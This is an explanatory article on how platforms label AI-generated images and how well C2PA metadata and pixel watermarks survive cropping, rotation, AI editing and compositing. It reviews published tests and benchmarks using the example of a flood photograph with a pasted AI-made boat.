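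None of these audits appears to have included composites. The *Post* used an untouched clip, and Indicator describes its files as images and videos that its reporter generated and then posted, so the labelling rates are best read as results for easy cases. The flood photograph would be harder to label. If someone had pasted in the boat with a program that doesn't support C2PA, the platform would receive no metadata about the boat and could label the image only by finding the generator's watermark in the pixels.

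### Checking a file without the platform's help

A viewer who sees no label can check the file with the AI companies' own tools. OpenAI has a public page that accepts images, audio files and PDFs and looks for OpenAI's C2PA metadata and SynthID marks. If it finds neither, the result doesn't rule out that OpenAI's tools were involved. Google lets people ask its Gemini app about SynthID marks in images, video and audio, and people had done so 50 million times by May 2026.

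These tools mostly detect their owners' marks, so a person who doesn't know which company's model generated the boat may have to try them one by one. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies, and Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a tool that identified every test image from its own generator.

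Reuters tested Meta's detection tool on cropped pictures, but did not test uploads to platforms. The tool identified all 40 pictures that Reuters had made with Muse Image. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, the tool missed 22 (55%), according to the report carried by GDN Online. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal, as the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, noted in its survey of such tools.

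A positive result can also mislead when only part of a work is synthetic, as with the boat's watermark in the flood photograph. OpenAI says its tool shows whether OpenAI's systems generated *or exported* a file, but the tool cannot confirm the content is unedited. Mistral describes the same problem with its text detector, which may flag an entire document when AI wrote only part of it.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

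In May 2024, Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" if their files contained what it called industry-standard indicators, the metadata that other companies' tools write. Photoshop writes this metadata when someone uses a generative feature, even for a small repair. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) criticized the label because it could appear on a picture that was at least 99% untouched by AI. Meta's account, published as Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, says the label surprised many creators who had made only minor edits.

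The metadata was probably accurate in many of these cases, since a model had changed some pixels. Meta mistakenly presented one step in a picture's history as a description of the whole picture.

In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers both generation and editing. Photographers still disliked having the label under their names, and in September Meta announced another change to "better reflect the extent of AI used" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*, 2024). Posts that AI had only edited would no longer show the label beneath the user's name. According to a report on techyes, viewers would have to open a menu in the corner of the post to find it. This was fairer to photographers, but it hid the information in exactly the cases where a viewer might want to know which part had changed.

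The problem returned in September 2026, when gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that an "AI Content" label was appearing on photographs edited with the background remover in Canva, a design program, while fully AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. The site suspected that Instagram was still reacting to metadata or traces of processing.

On 2 December 2026, Instagram and Facebook began penalising missing AI labels. Creators must disclose photorealistic AI images and video, and realistic audio, that people could mistake for recordings. If Meta detects an undisclosed post, it stops recommending it until the creator adds a label or wins an appeal, and accounts that repeatedly break the rule may lose all recommendations. The rule exempts minor AI edits and obviously stylised work such as cartoons, and a label will not by itself reduce a post's reach (Sunnetci,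 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*).

The exemption covers a photographer who removes a speck of dust, but it is unclear whether it covers the flood photograph. The boat fills only 15% of the frame but turns a picture of a flooded street into a picture of a rescue. The photograph would be exempt under a rule based on the area that AI changed, but not under one based on what viewers would wrongly believe. No metadata field records the latter.

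Enforcement also depends on detection. Meta's labelling has relied on creators' disclosures and on signals in the file, so someone who uses a generator that marks its output is easier to catch than someone who uses an unmarked model or posts a screen recording. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram concedes its systems "may not always get this right".

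*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes sample labels from November, part of a test by X, that would indicate how AI was used in a post and why X's automated system flagged it. These labels come closer to what composites need, but Young and colleagues recommend that platforms go further by validating the C2PA manifest, letting users explore or download it, and preserving the details of where edits occurred. For the flood photograph, that would mean an outline around the boat and a thumbnail of the original street. The researchers also recommend showing the public only results that a validator can confirm with high confidence, which would leave much media unlabeled for some time.

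### How people read labels, and how they read their absence

Labels inform people, at least when people notice them. Gamage, Bandara and colleagues, in *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), showed 911 people social media posts, some with one of ten label designs and some with none. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but did not significantly change their willingness to like, comment on or share it.

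People may also read more into a label than it states. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. Participants tended to assume that the label meant AI had done all the work without supervision. Labels on pictures may work differently, but the same assumption upset photographers in 2024.

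Labelling some items also changes how people judge the unlabelled ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines. Readers then judged the headlines without warnings, including false ones, to be more accurate than did readers who saw no warnings at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing warning no longer looked like approval. Instagram's plan to label photographs that come with a camera's Content Credentials, which Google described in May 2026, could work like those verified marks if enough cameras sign their pictures. Until then, most genuine photographs will have no label either.

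In Brumfiel's *OpenAI's Sora app may be going away*, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a study in which people told real videos from AI-generated ones with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse on the real videos, which Farid attributes to people no longer trusting their eyes. Missing labels may therefore reassure some viewers and leave others doubting genuine footage, and neither group has good reason for its belief because labelling is patchy. In March 2026, anyone who took a missing label on Instagram as a sign of a real photograph would have been wrong about 90 of Indicator's 105 pictures.

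## Which edits can a whole-image watermark survive?

When the flood photograph reaches a platform without its metadata, any remaining evidence has to come from the pixels. A camera maker, image generator or editing program may have embedded a whole-image watermark in them. Whether a decoder can still read the watermark depends on how it was embedded and what people have done to the picture since.

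### Marking a finished picture

Many global watermarks go into a picture after it exists, so they work on camera photographs as well as AI output. Engineers train two neural networks together: an encoder that adds a payload to a picture, and a decoder that recovers it. Gowal and colleagues set out the training problem for Google's SynthID-Image roughly as follows:

minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(*x*, *c*))), *c*), subject to d(*x*, f(*x*, *c*)) ≤ ε

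During training, an encoder network puts a payload into a picture, a randomly chosen distortion such as compression or a crop damages the result, and a decoder network tries to read the payload. Both networks are adjusted to reduce the number of wrong bits, within a limit on how much the mark may change the picture's appearance. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to put its signal where these distortions leave it readable. Google treats detection as a separate problem, so its decoder can report that a mark is present even when it cannot recover the payload.

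A larger ε allows a stronger but more visible mark. StegaStamp (2020) resists noise and compression almost perfectly, but human raters in Google's comparison noticed more flaws in its output than in any other tool's. Logos, sketches and nearly uniform pictures have little texture to hide a signal in, and Google suggests leaving some of them unmarked. Young and colleagues add that robust techniques are lacking for pictures made only of pure black and white. *Pixel Seal* (2025), from Meta, drops the pixel-by-pixel comparison used in training to keep marks invisible, because its developers consider it unreliable. It relies instead on adversarial training, in which a second network learns to spot marked pictures.

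Repetition also makes a watermark more robust. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the message from the codeword, a longer string with redundant bits that let a decoder correct errors. An encoder can then spread each bit over many places. *OF-SemWat* (Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, 2025) does this without neural networks. It hides a 1,000-bit description in a picture of about a million pixels, spreading each bit over 128 values in the picture's frequency spectrum at positions set by a secret key. It uses medium frequencies because people notice changes to low ones and compression tends to discard high ones. The decoder combines all the readings for a bit, so damage to some of them rarely changes the result.

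### Marking the noise a picture starts from

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Its operator can put a watermark into that starting noise. To read the watermark, software runs the process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise.

Tree-Ring, an early example, puts a pattern of rings into the noise's frequency spectrum. It shows only that a mark is present, but Gaussian Shading can carry a payload. In its simplest form, each bit determines whether a noise value comes from the upper or lower half of the bell curve. Scrambling the bits with a secret key makes about half of them ones, so the noise as a whole looks ordinary.

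These marks require access to the generator and cannot be added to an existing photograph in this way. Reading them is also slow because it requires running the model backwards. Google wanted one mark for all its generators and expects decoders to run far more often than encoders, so it chose to mark finished pictures.

### Why a slight rotation can do more harm than heavy compression

*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) separates changes that weaken a mark from changes that displace it. JPEG compression discards faint, fine detail, which is also where a signal is easiest to hide. Designers can compensate by making the mark stronger or coarser, or by repeating it more, but a stronger mark does not help when rotation has misaligned it.

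Rotating a 512-pixel-wide picture by 5° moves the midpoint of each edge by about 22 pixels. If each bit occupies a block 16 pixels wide, the decoder reads a neighbouring bit there. Longer payloads make this worse because they need smaller blocks. In the grid-based marks that Bistroń and Piotrowski studied, a 64-bit payload on a 256-pixel-wide picture has blocks 32 pixels wide, while a 16,384-bit payload has blocks only 2 pixels wide. A 2-pixel shift hardly affects the first mark but moves every bit of the second into the next block.

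Training a decoder on rotated and cropped images helps it read a watermark that has been displaced. The alternative is synchronisation, which adds a hidden reference signal so that software can undo the displacement before decoding. MaXsive, which marks the starting noise, uses an X-shaped pattern as the reference signal and carries the message separately. SyncSeal adds only the reference signal, so it can work with other watermarks.

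Some patterns need less correction because of their shape. A ring looks the same after any rotation, so Tree-Ring should resist rotation, but the step that recovers the noise handles rotated images differently. Bistroń and Piotrowski cite a test in which all but one of the watermarks failed under rotation, and its authors blamed this step.

Compression causes a different problem in training. Networks learn by calculating how a small change in the picture would affect the errors, and the rounding steps in real codecs block this calculation. Engineers therefore use a smooth imitation of the codec, or freeze the encoder and train only the decoder on pictures compressed with the real codec. Meta's Video Seal reported gains from adding decoder-only training at the end. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that such training made the watermark harder to read, but their encoder had been trained without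 any distortion, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

### A crop to a quarter of the area

A decoder might read a 100-bit payload by adding up many faint readings for each bit, with the picture's own detail acting as random interference. If each bit's total on the undamaged picture lies on average four standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold between 0 and 1, the decoder gets almost every bit right.

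If an editor keeps only a quarter of the image's area, a quarter of the readings remain, so the signal falls to a quarter. Random interference grows with the square root of the number of readings, so it falls only to half. The margin shrinks from four standard deviations to two, and the decoder reads each bit correctly 97.7% of the time. This assumes that the encoder spread every bit evenly over the frame and that the decoder knows exactly which part of the original it has.

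With about 98 of 100 bits correct, detection is safe, because a test needs only 66 correct bits for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But all 100 bits are correct only 10% of the time, so the identifier usually cannot be recovered exactly without error correction.

If the encoder had instead put each bit in one place, 25 bits would survive and the decoder would guess the other 75. It would get 62.5 bits right on average, and only about a quarter of such crops would reach 66. Decoding is even less accurate when the crop's position is lost. If a platform enlarges the crop to the original size, a decoder without synchronisation or training on crops reads it as the full frame and does no better than guessing.

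### What the tests found

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs using 30 kinds of change. The table gives the share of watermarked pictures that each tool detected when each change was at its strongest setting, at an average false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Kind of change | SynthID-O (136 bits) | StegaStamp (100 bits) | TrustMark-Q (100 bits) | VideoSeal 1.0 (256 bits) |
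|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Quality loss, such as compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text and logo overlays | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 100% | 16% | 26% | 52% |
| Combinations | 98% | 27% | 21% | 31% |

StegaStamp and TrustMark-Q watermarks survive every edit in the table that leaves the pixels in place, but most are lost when the pixels move. SynthID-O does far better, though these are its developer's results. Its payload is less durable than its detection signal. Under the strongest combinations of edits, the decoder read 89.5% of the 136 bits correctly, leaving about 14 wrong, so an identifier would need strong error correction.

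The overlays in this test were text and logos, so the caption on the flood photograph is an easy case. Google did not report results for large pasted objects or AI editing.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent comparison, testing 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of change and attack on 1,000 pictures from each of two main collections. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Rotation by anything other than a right angle broke many that were otherwise robust. Exceptions included DWSF, MaskWM and DFT-Circle, which have built-in synchronisation, and Pixel Seal, which held up partly because of its training. Longer payloads helped only up to a point, and a 1,024-bit watermark did no better than similar ones with shorter payloads.

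Abud and colleagues set a stricter false-positive rate of 0.01%, but they assumed that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture are as random as coin tosses, an assumption Google's team rejects. In discussing their results, Abud and colleagues do not cover captions or pasted objects. Yao and colleagues tested pixel replacement, but on watermarks confined to a region of the image.

Tondi and colleagues replaced up to 25% of each of 100 marked AI-generated pictures with unmarked pixels, and the decoder still recovered all 1,000 bits. In the flood photograph, a mark on the street should likewise survive the boat covering 15% of it. In the tests, the mark had 4.7% wrong bits after a 30% crop, while EditGuard, an older tool, did no better than chance after a 10% crop. The replacement pixels came from an unmarked copy of the same picture, which is an easier test than pasting in foreign material,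 and the paper reports bit errors but no false-positive rate.

Deployed tools can perform worse than these figures suggest, as Reuters' test of Meta's public tool on cropped pictures showed. The mark may still have been partly readable in those pictures, since a company may choose a cautious detection threshold for a public tool.

### When an AI editor redraws the whole picture

Many AI editors regenerate every pixel when given an instruction such as "make it evening". The result may show the same street, but the instruction doesn't require the editor to reproduce a watermark too faint for people to see. Bistroń and Piotrowski point out that this differs from ordinary damage because the editor replaces the material that carried the watermark. The risk also grows as generators improve, whereas a given JPEG setting always does about the same harm.

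Fu, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Editing*, added noise to 1,000 watermarked pictures and regenerated them by having Stable Diffusion remove the noise without a prompt. Before regeneration, decoders recovered the complete message from every picture. Afterwards, they recovered it from 2% to 5% of pictures for four of the watermarks and from 12% for VINE, a watermark designed to survive AI editing. A test for the presence of a known watermark might have succeeded more often, because it doesn't require the complete message. Abud and colleagues measured detection and also found regeneration to be the most destructive kind of change.

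Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, used real editing instructions to alter watermarked pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor that follows written requests. At a detection threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, 16% to 24% of the marks remained detectable in bedroom pictures, 34% to 42% in church pictures, and 61% to 75% in everyday photographs. The bedroom and church requests changed the type of scene, while those for everyday photographs included small additions and lighting changes. An older editor, DiffusionCLIP, left at least 95% of the marks detectable, so the survival rate for one editor does not reliably predict the rate for another.

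Wu and colleagues retrained two decoders on as many as 3,200 edited pictures, and detection barely improved. They conclude that the edits had destroyed the watermark's information, and they support this with a mathematical bound. If an edited picture retains *I* bits of information about a random *B*-bit message, any decoder fails to recover the whole message with probability at least 1 − (*I* + 1)/*B*. With 10 bits left of a 100-bit message, it fails at least 89% of the time. However, the experiment did not measure *I*, and the retrained decoders memorised their training pictures, so a different decoder might still find some trace of the watermark.

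SafeMark changes the editor so that it preserves the watermark. Training penalises the editor when a frozen watermark decoder misreads the edited picture or when the edit differs from the original editor's output. For FLUX.1 Kontext, SafeMark changes only the last 6 of 28 generation steps, after the layout is settled. Detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%. The editor also preserved new random messages, and at most 1.1% of unmarked pictures tested positive, so it was not simply adding a mark to every picture. However, each test set had only 30 pictures, and the researchers trained the editor separately for each watermark and type of picture.

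SafeMark depends on the company that runs the editor, and anyone can use a different editor. Preserving a watermark can also mislead people. If a camera maker uses a watermark to certify that a photograph is authentic, an editor that preserves the mark when changing the scene makes the altered picture look authentic.

Marks in the starting noise are the main exception among existing schemes. Abud and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading and MaXsive survived regeneration much better than marks added after the image was generated. One plausible reason is that the starting noise shapes the picture's broad structure, which a faithful regeneration has to keep. Such a mark could protect the generator's original boat picture, but not the street, which came from a camera.

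An editing service may also add its own watermark on export. Abud and colleagues found that a watermark made with a different method usually does limited damage to the existing one. But applying the same method twice generally erases the first payload, unless the method uses a secret key and the second key is different. If two companies use the same keyless method, the image may carry only the identifier of the last one to process it.

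### When the marked picture becomes a small part of another

So far the watermark has covered most of the frame. If someone places a whole watermarked AI-generated picture as an inset in a larger unmarked photograph, a decoder that reads the whole frame has two problems.

Pasting a watermarked image into a larger frame can misalign the mark with the decoder. An inset with the same proportions as the frame that fills 15% of its area has sides 39% as long. If a decoder shrinks the frame to 256 by 256 pixels, the entire mark would occupy a patch about 99 pixels wide, at the wrong scale and probably in the wrong position. Shrinking also blurs away the pattern's finest details.

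The other problem is dilution, which remains even if synchronisation solves the first. The decoder combines readings from the whole frame, and the unmarked part adds interference without adding signal. In the model from the crop example, a margin of four standard deviations falls to 4*s*, where *s* is the marked share of the frame. If the decoder knew the inset's outline and ignored everything else, the margin would be 4√*s*, the same as for a crop of that size. The table shows how many of 100 bits the decoder would read correctly on average.

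| Marked share of the frame | Reading the whole frame | Reading only the inset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 99.8 |
| 25% | 84 | 98 |
| 15% | 73 | 94 |
| 5% | 58 | 81 |

At 15%, the whole-frame decoder would usually still pass the 66-bit threshold but would almost never recover the full identifier. At 5%, it would usually fail to detect the watermark, although a decoder given the watermark's location would find it easily. Actual results depend on the watermark's strength, and the first column assumes perfect alignment, so an ordinary decoder should do worse.

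The boat in the flood photograph is a harder case than an inset because whoever pasted it cut it out of the generated picture and threw away the watermarked background. If the boat filled half of that picture, cutting it out removed about half of the signal.

Software can search for an inset by running the decoder on many overlapping windows at several scales, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm. With 100 independent windows and a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each, nearly 10% of unmarked pictures would test positive somewhere. The detection threshold therefore has to be higher, which makes faint marks harder to find. Gowal and colleagues list these "fractional watermarks" among the problems that still need work.

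## Can a watermark show which part of a picture is AI-made?

Local watermarking tries to identify which pixels carry the mark, which a whole-frame decoder doesn't do. The resulting map could show a viewer which part of a picture came from a marked source.

What the map shows depends on which pixels the generator marked. If a service erases a lamp-post from a street photograph, fills the gap and marks only the new pixels, the map outlines the AI-made part. If the service marks its entire output, the map covers the whole picture. An ordinary whole-image mark may be enough to locate an object cut out of a generated picture, like the boat in the flood photograph, if a decoder can read the mark from such a small piece.

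### Finding the mark before reading it

*Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) treats watermark decoding as segmentation, which assigns each pixel in a picture to a category. For every pixel, the network outputs a score for whether a watermark is present and a guess at each of the 32 payload bits. Software then averages the guesses from pixels whose score passes a threshold. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained the network on composites made by pasting watermarked areas shaped like rectangles, brush strokes and real objects into unmarked pictures, then cropping, rotating or compressing the results.

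Sander and colleagues pasted marked fragments covering 10% of the frame onto different backgrounds. Watermark Anything detected all of them and got 96.5% of the bits right, while TrustMark, a whole-image tool from Adobe, detected 1.3%. They chose to count a picture as watermarked only if the marked area reached 7% of the pixels, which kept false alarms rare. At that setting, the boat in the flood photograph would trigger a detection if it filled 15% of the frame, but not if it filled 5%, even if the map outlined it perfectly.

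*Mask Image Watermarking* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MaskWM, first called MaskMark, which uses separate networks to locate the watermark and read it. One network maps the marked area, software blacks out everything outside it, and a second network reads the payload from what is left. When the marked area was small, decoding worked worst on the whole picture, better on the predicted area alone, and best on the true area. MaskWM read nearly every bit from pictures with only 5% of their area marked. One version also gives the mask to the encoder, which then concentrates the signal in the chosen region. It can carry 64 or 128 bits, with some loss of accuracy, while Sander and colleagues found it hard to train their network on messages longer than 32 bits.

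*Where is the Watermark?* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2025) describes a method that checks each block of the picture with a statistical test instead of a trained network. The encoder divides each block into small tiles and computes wavelet coefficients, numbers that here summarise a tile's brightness at a coarse scale. A secret key and the block's average brightness determine which ranges of values are "green" and which are "red", and the encoder moves every red coefficient into a green range. A checker with the key then counts the green coefficients. With the paper's example settings, a block 96 pixels wide has 144 coefficients per colour channel. About 72 of them, give or take 6, should be green in an unmarked block, and nearly all of them in a marked block.

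This test is much easier to explain than a neural network's output, but the map is coarse. A picture 512 pixels wide holds only 25 complete blocks, and the boat would fill about four of them. On one unmarked example picture, the test wrongly flagged 8.3% of the area before a clean-up step, or about two blocks in a 512-pixel-wide picture. The mark has no payload, so it can distinguish two sources only if they use different keys.

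### Marks that show where a picture changed

A tamper-localising mark covers the whole picture, and software later looks for places where the mark is damaged or missing. EditGuard, for example, hides a plain-coloured template in the picture along with a separate payload. Its decoder recovers the template and compares it pixel by pixel with the original template, and the places that differ are probably the edited ones. It is hard to design a template that survives compression but breaks under editing. In Hu and colleagues' tests, ordinary distortions reduced EditGuard's payload to about 55% bit accuracy, close to guessing.

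*TAG-WM* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts both signals in the noise from which a diffusion model starts. The software estimates that noise from the finished picture and compares its location bits with the ones the generator used. The estimate is imperfect, so about 14.5% of the bits are wrong even in untouched areas. In an altered area the bits are random, so half are wrong. Each 8-by-8-pixel patch has only four location bits, which is too few to judge it, but a square of 25 patches has 100. About 15 errors in that square would suggest an intact area, and about 50 an altered one.

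The map also helps the decoder recover the payload. The generator repeats each of the 256 payload bits 64 times across the noise, and the decoder ignores copies in altered areas when it takes a majority vote on each bit. With 70% of the picture altered, TAG-WM's bit accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than that of Gaussian Shading, an earlier starting-noise watermark. With 80% altered, the difference was 10 points.

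In a composite, a damaged area of the watermark is weak evidence of AI. Suppose a press agency puts a tamper-localising mark on a street photograph, and someone later adds a caption and pastes in an AI-generated boat. The mark would be damaged where the boat is, but also where the caption is, and a pasted photograph of a real boat would cause the same damage. To learn that AI made the boat, a checker needs a mark that was already in the boat image before it was pasted.

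### The September 2026 benchmark

The developers of local watermarks mostly tested their own tools, each on different pictures and edits. Yao and colleagues ran five tools through the same tests in September 2026. MaskWM and Watermark Anything are designed to mark part of a picture. The other three, OmniGuard (a successor to EditGuard), Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's PixelSeal, normally mark whole pictures, so the researchers confined their payload signal to a region.

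Each tool marked 800 pictures, 200 from each of four collections, all resized to 512 by 512 pixels. The marked regions averaged 15.2% of the frame in one collection, 12.5% in another and 8.8% in the remaining two. They followed the outlines of real objects in two collections and were random shapes in the other two. The researchers applied 55 transformations to every marked picture. The decoders received neither the original picture nor the location of the marked region.

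Five of the seven authors work at Garandor, an Edinburgh company that also hosts the benchmark's code. None of the five tools is Garandor's. Garandor works on watermarking, so it could benefit from showing that other people's tools aren't ready, but others can check the methods and settings in the paper.

Before any transformation, MaskWM had a mean evidence score of 17.08 and a bit accuracy of 97.3%. PixelSeal scored 6.73, although it was not designed for small regions, and Watermark Anything scored 3.39, just above the reference level of 3. The table shows results for MaskWM, the strongest tool, after different transformations.

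| Change to the marked picture | MaskWM's mean evidence score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1 |
| Colour changes, filters, noise, compression and frequency changes | 11.5 to 15.3, depending on the type |
| Mirroring left to right | 12.4 |
| Ten geometric changes, including cropping and rotation | 5.1 |
| Turning upside down by a vertical flip | below 0.5 |
| JPEG compression, then a crop, then halving the brightness | below 0.5 |
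| Extending the picture past its edges with AI | below 0.5 |
| Pasting other material in a random place | 8.8 to 16.0, depending on overlap with the mark |
| AI inpainting in a random place | close to 0 |
| Replacing the marked region itself | below 1 |

PixelSeal stayed above 3 both after pasting and under every type of distortion except noise. The other three tools fell below 3 under all five types of distortion, so a mark that Watermark Anything could only just read on a clean picture was usually unconvincing after compression.

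The row with three steps is the most discouraging for media in circulation. Compression and a crop to half the area are much like what a social platform and one user would do to the flood photograph. MaskWM withstands compression well when it is the only edit. The test also halved the brightness, which few people would do, and the benchmark does not show which step did the most harm.

This test was also easier on the marks than a real composite would be, because the researchers embedded each one in place, at its final size. Someone who pastes a generated boat into a photograph will usually shrink or rotate it first, and the decoder then has to recover the mark despite that change and any later changes to the finished picture.

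Region size affects even the best tools. Yao and colleagues averaged the results over all the transformations for the two collections with object-shaped regions. In the collection of everyday photographs, MaskWM scored 3.84 when the region covered less than 3% of the frame and 9.71 when it covered 40% to 85%. PixelSeal scored 0.36 and 27.42 for the same size ranges. A whole-image mark with a 256-bit payload, such as PixelSeal, can therefore be stronger evidence than a local mark when the fragment is large, but nearly useless when it is small.

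### A puzzle about Watermark Anything

Watermark Anything's developers reported that it got about 31 of 32 bits (97%) right when 10% of a picture was marked. Yao and colleagues found only 70% bit accuracy on regions of about the same size. The difference may come from the strength of the watermark.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels, measures how closely a marked picture matches the original. A higher figure means a fainter mark, and a 20-decibel increase means pixel changes one-tenth as large. Sander and colleagues measured about 38 decibels with the whole picture marked. Confining the same mark to a ninth of the frame should add about 9.5 decibels, for a total of roughly 48. Yao and colleagues measured 62.5, well above that estimate. The same calculation works well for MaskWM, which had 39.5 decibels over a whole picture in its developers' tests and 49.5 in the benchmark.

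If this reasoning is right, the benchmark ran Watermark Anything with pixel changes about a fifth as large as those its developers used, and its scores understate what the tool can do. MaskWM's lead would then be partly due to a stronger mark. Yao and colleagues do report that MaskWM altered its pictures more than any other tool, and they recommend that future tests vary each method's watermark strength.

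### Why an AI edit elsewhere destroys the mark

Yao and colleagues varied where the edit fell to find out why inpainting ruins watermarks it barely touches. MaskWM's score stayed near zero whether the edit covered less than 10% of the marked region or more than 70%, which suggests that the damage does not come from covering the mark. Keeping the edit outside the region did not help either. The score was 0.45 when the edit touched the region and 0.35 when it did not.

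The result was very different when the researchers pasted material from another photograph into the same kind of random area. MaskWM scored 15.95 at low overlap and still 8.75 when most of the region was gone. Pasting changes only the pixels it covers, while the inpainting program, which uses Stable Diffusion, rewrites the whole picture.

When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the selected area as a control, MaskWM's score returned to between 14.6 and 17.5 at every level of overlap, about as high as on an untouched picture. Nearly all the damage had therefore come from the editor changing pixels outside the selected area, rather than from the new content inside it.

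In the flood photograph, erasing a lamp-post at the far end of the street could therefore make the boat's watermark unreadable. Editing software can avoid this fairly simply by pasting the original pixels back outside the selection before it saves the file. This would not help when the selection covers the marked object, or with edits such as relighting a scene, which need to change the whole picture.

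Texture made the damage slightly worse. Among marked regions that the edit hardly overlapped, MaskWM scored 1.53 in the smoothest fifth and 0.36 in the fifth with the most edges. All of these scores are poor, but the lower scores in textured areas are inconvenient because designers prefer to hide marks there, where people are least likely to notice them.

### Locating a mark without decoding it

A decoder can locate a watermark without being able to read it. After a vertical flip, the mark was still in the pixels, upside down, and MaskWM's map matched the marked region with an intersection over union of 0.90, the same as on an untouched picture. However, its bit accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. In a case like this, a checker could correctly outline the boat as marked but couldn't tell which generator or account it came from.

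Yao and colleagues found the same split after replacing the marked region itself, though this result is harder to interpret. When they pasted foreign material over the entire region, MaskWM's map still matched it with a score of 0.67, and Watermark Anything's with 0.70. When they inpainted the region, the scores were 0.78 and 0.91. They take this as evidence that a mark's location can survive when its payload does not. But the edits removed the pixels that carried the mark, and Watermark Anything had scored only 0.29 on the untouched pictures. Its map fit about three times as well after inpainting, so it was probably responding to something other than the mark, such as the difference in texture between the new patch and its surroundings.

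If that is the explanation, the map can wrongly mark real content as AI-made. If somebody replaced the AI-made boat with a photograph of a real one, the software might still outline it as watermarked. A platform would be safer treating the outline as a hint until the payload, or a presence test calibrated on unmarked composites, confirms it.

### What synchronisation costs

Yao and colleagues repeated every test with SyncSeal's reference signal added to correct misalignment. MaskWM's average score under the ten geometric changes rose from 5.1 to 10.9, and its score after a diagonal flip rose from 0.5 to 12.4. MaskWM still failed after a vertical flip or AI extension of the canvas. The extra signal lowered PixelSeal's score even on untouched pictures, perhaps because its decoder had not been trained on the two signals together.

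The reference signal has to cover the whole picture, so much of the advantage of a small, discreet mark disappears.

| Tool | PSNR with the local mark only | PSNR with SyncSeal added |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark Anything | 62.5 dB | 43.6 dB |
| PixelSeal | 56.8 dB | 43.4 dB |
| TrustMark | 54.1 dB | 43.0 dB |
| OmniGuard | 51.4 dB | 42.7 dB |
| MaskWM | 49.5 dB | 42.3 dB |

For MaskWM, the typical change per pixel goes from a little under one brightness level (on a scale of 0 to 255) to about two. Few people would notice that on a phone. Yao and colleagues consider the loss of quality acceptable for social media previews but not for professional photography or medical imaging.

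### Two marked sources in one picture

The benchmark put one marked region in each picture. A composite may well have several, and the evidence on that comes from other experiments.

The simplest case is two fragments side by side, marked by the same tool. Sander and colleagues marked five separate squares, each covering 10% of a picture, with five different messages. Their software groups pixels whose decoded strings differ by at most one bit, so users don't have to specify the number of messages in advance. It found the squares and read the messages accurately, but only because a second round of training had included pictures with up to three messages. Without that training, the network assigned the same wrong string to every marked pixel.

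After a horizontal flip and a contrast change, more than 95% of the bits in the messages the method found were still correct, but it failed when the researchers added JPEG compression at quality 80, a mild setting. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with squares half that size and found that MaskWM was better than Watermark Anything at both reading and locating the marks. Its accuracy fell as they added more marks and then rotated the picture, because rotation cut into the squares in the corners.

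Marks can also overlap. If the editing program watermarks the flood photograph on export, its mark lies on top of the generator's mark in the boat. *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks* (Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested every pairing of eight open-source methods, in both orders, on 1,020 stock pictures and measured how often the whole payload was read correctly. Most first marks survived with a moderate loss of accuracy, although the researchers had expected the second mark to wipe them out. There were exceptions, such as RoSteALS, which cut the accuracy of an earlier mark by up to 76%. The second mark nearly always remained readable, but two marks always reduced picture quality more than one did. When the researchers weakened both marks to compensate, accuracy fell, often sharply.

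Here too, adding a second mark from the same method, or from a closely related one such as another version of TrustMark, made the first payload unreadable in every picture. A decoder of this kind returns one string, so it could report only one payload even if traces of both were present. Watermark Anything still detected a mark in all 100 pictures on which its developers had overlaid two of its marks, but that test did not check whether either message could be read.

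This matters more as companies adopt the same technology, such as SynthID, which both OpenAI and Google use. If someone pastes a ChatGPT boat into a street picture and exports the result through a Google tool, both marks could come from the same family. Petrov and colleagues tested only open-source tools, so their findings don't show whether SynthID can keep two payloads apart.

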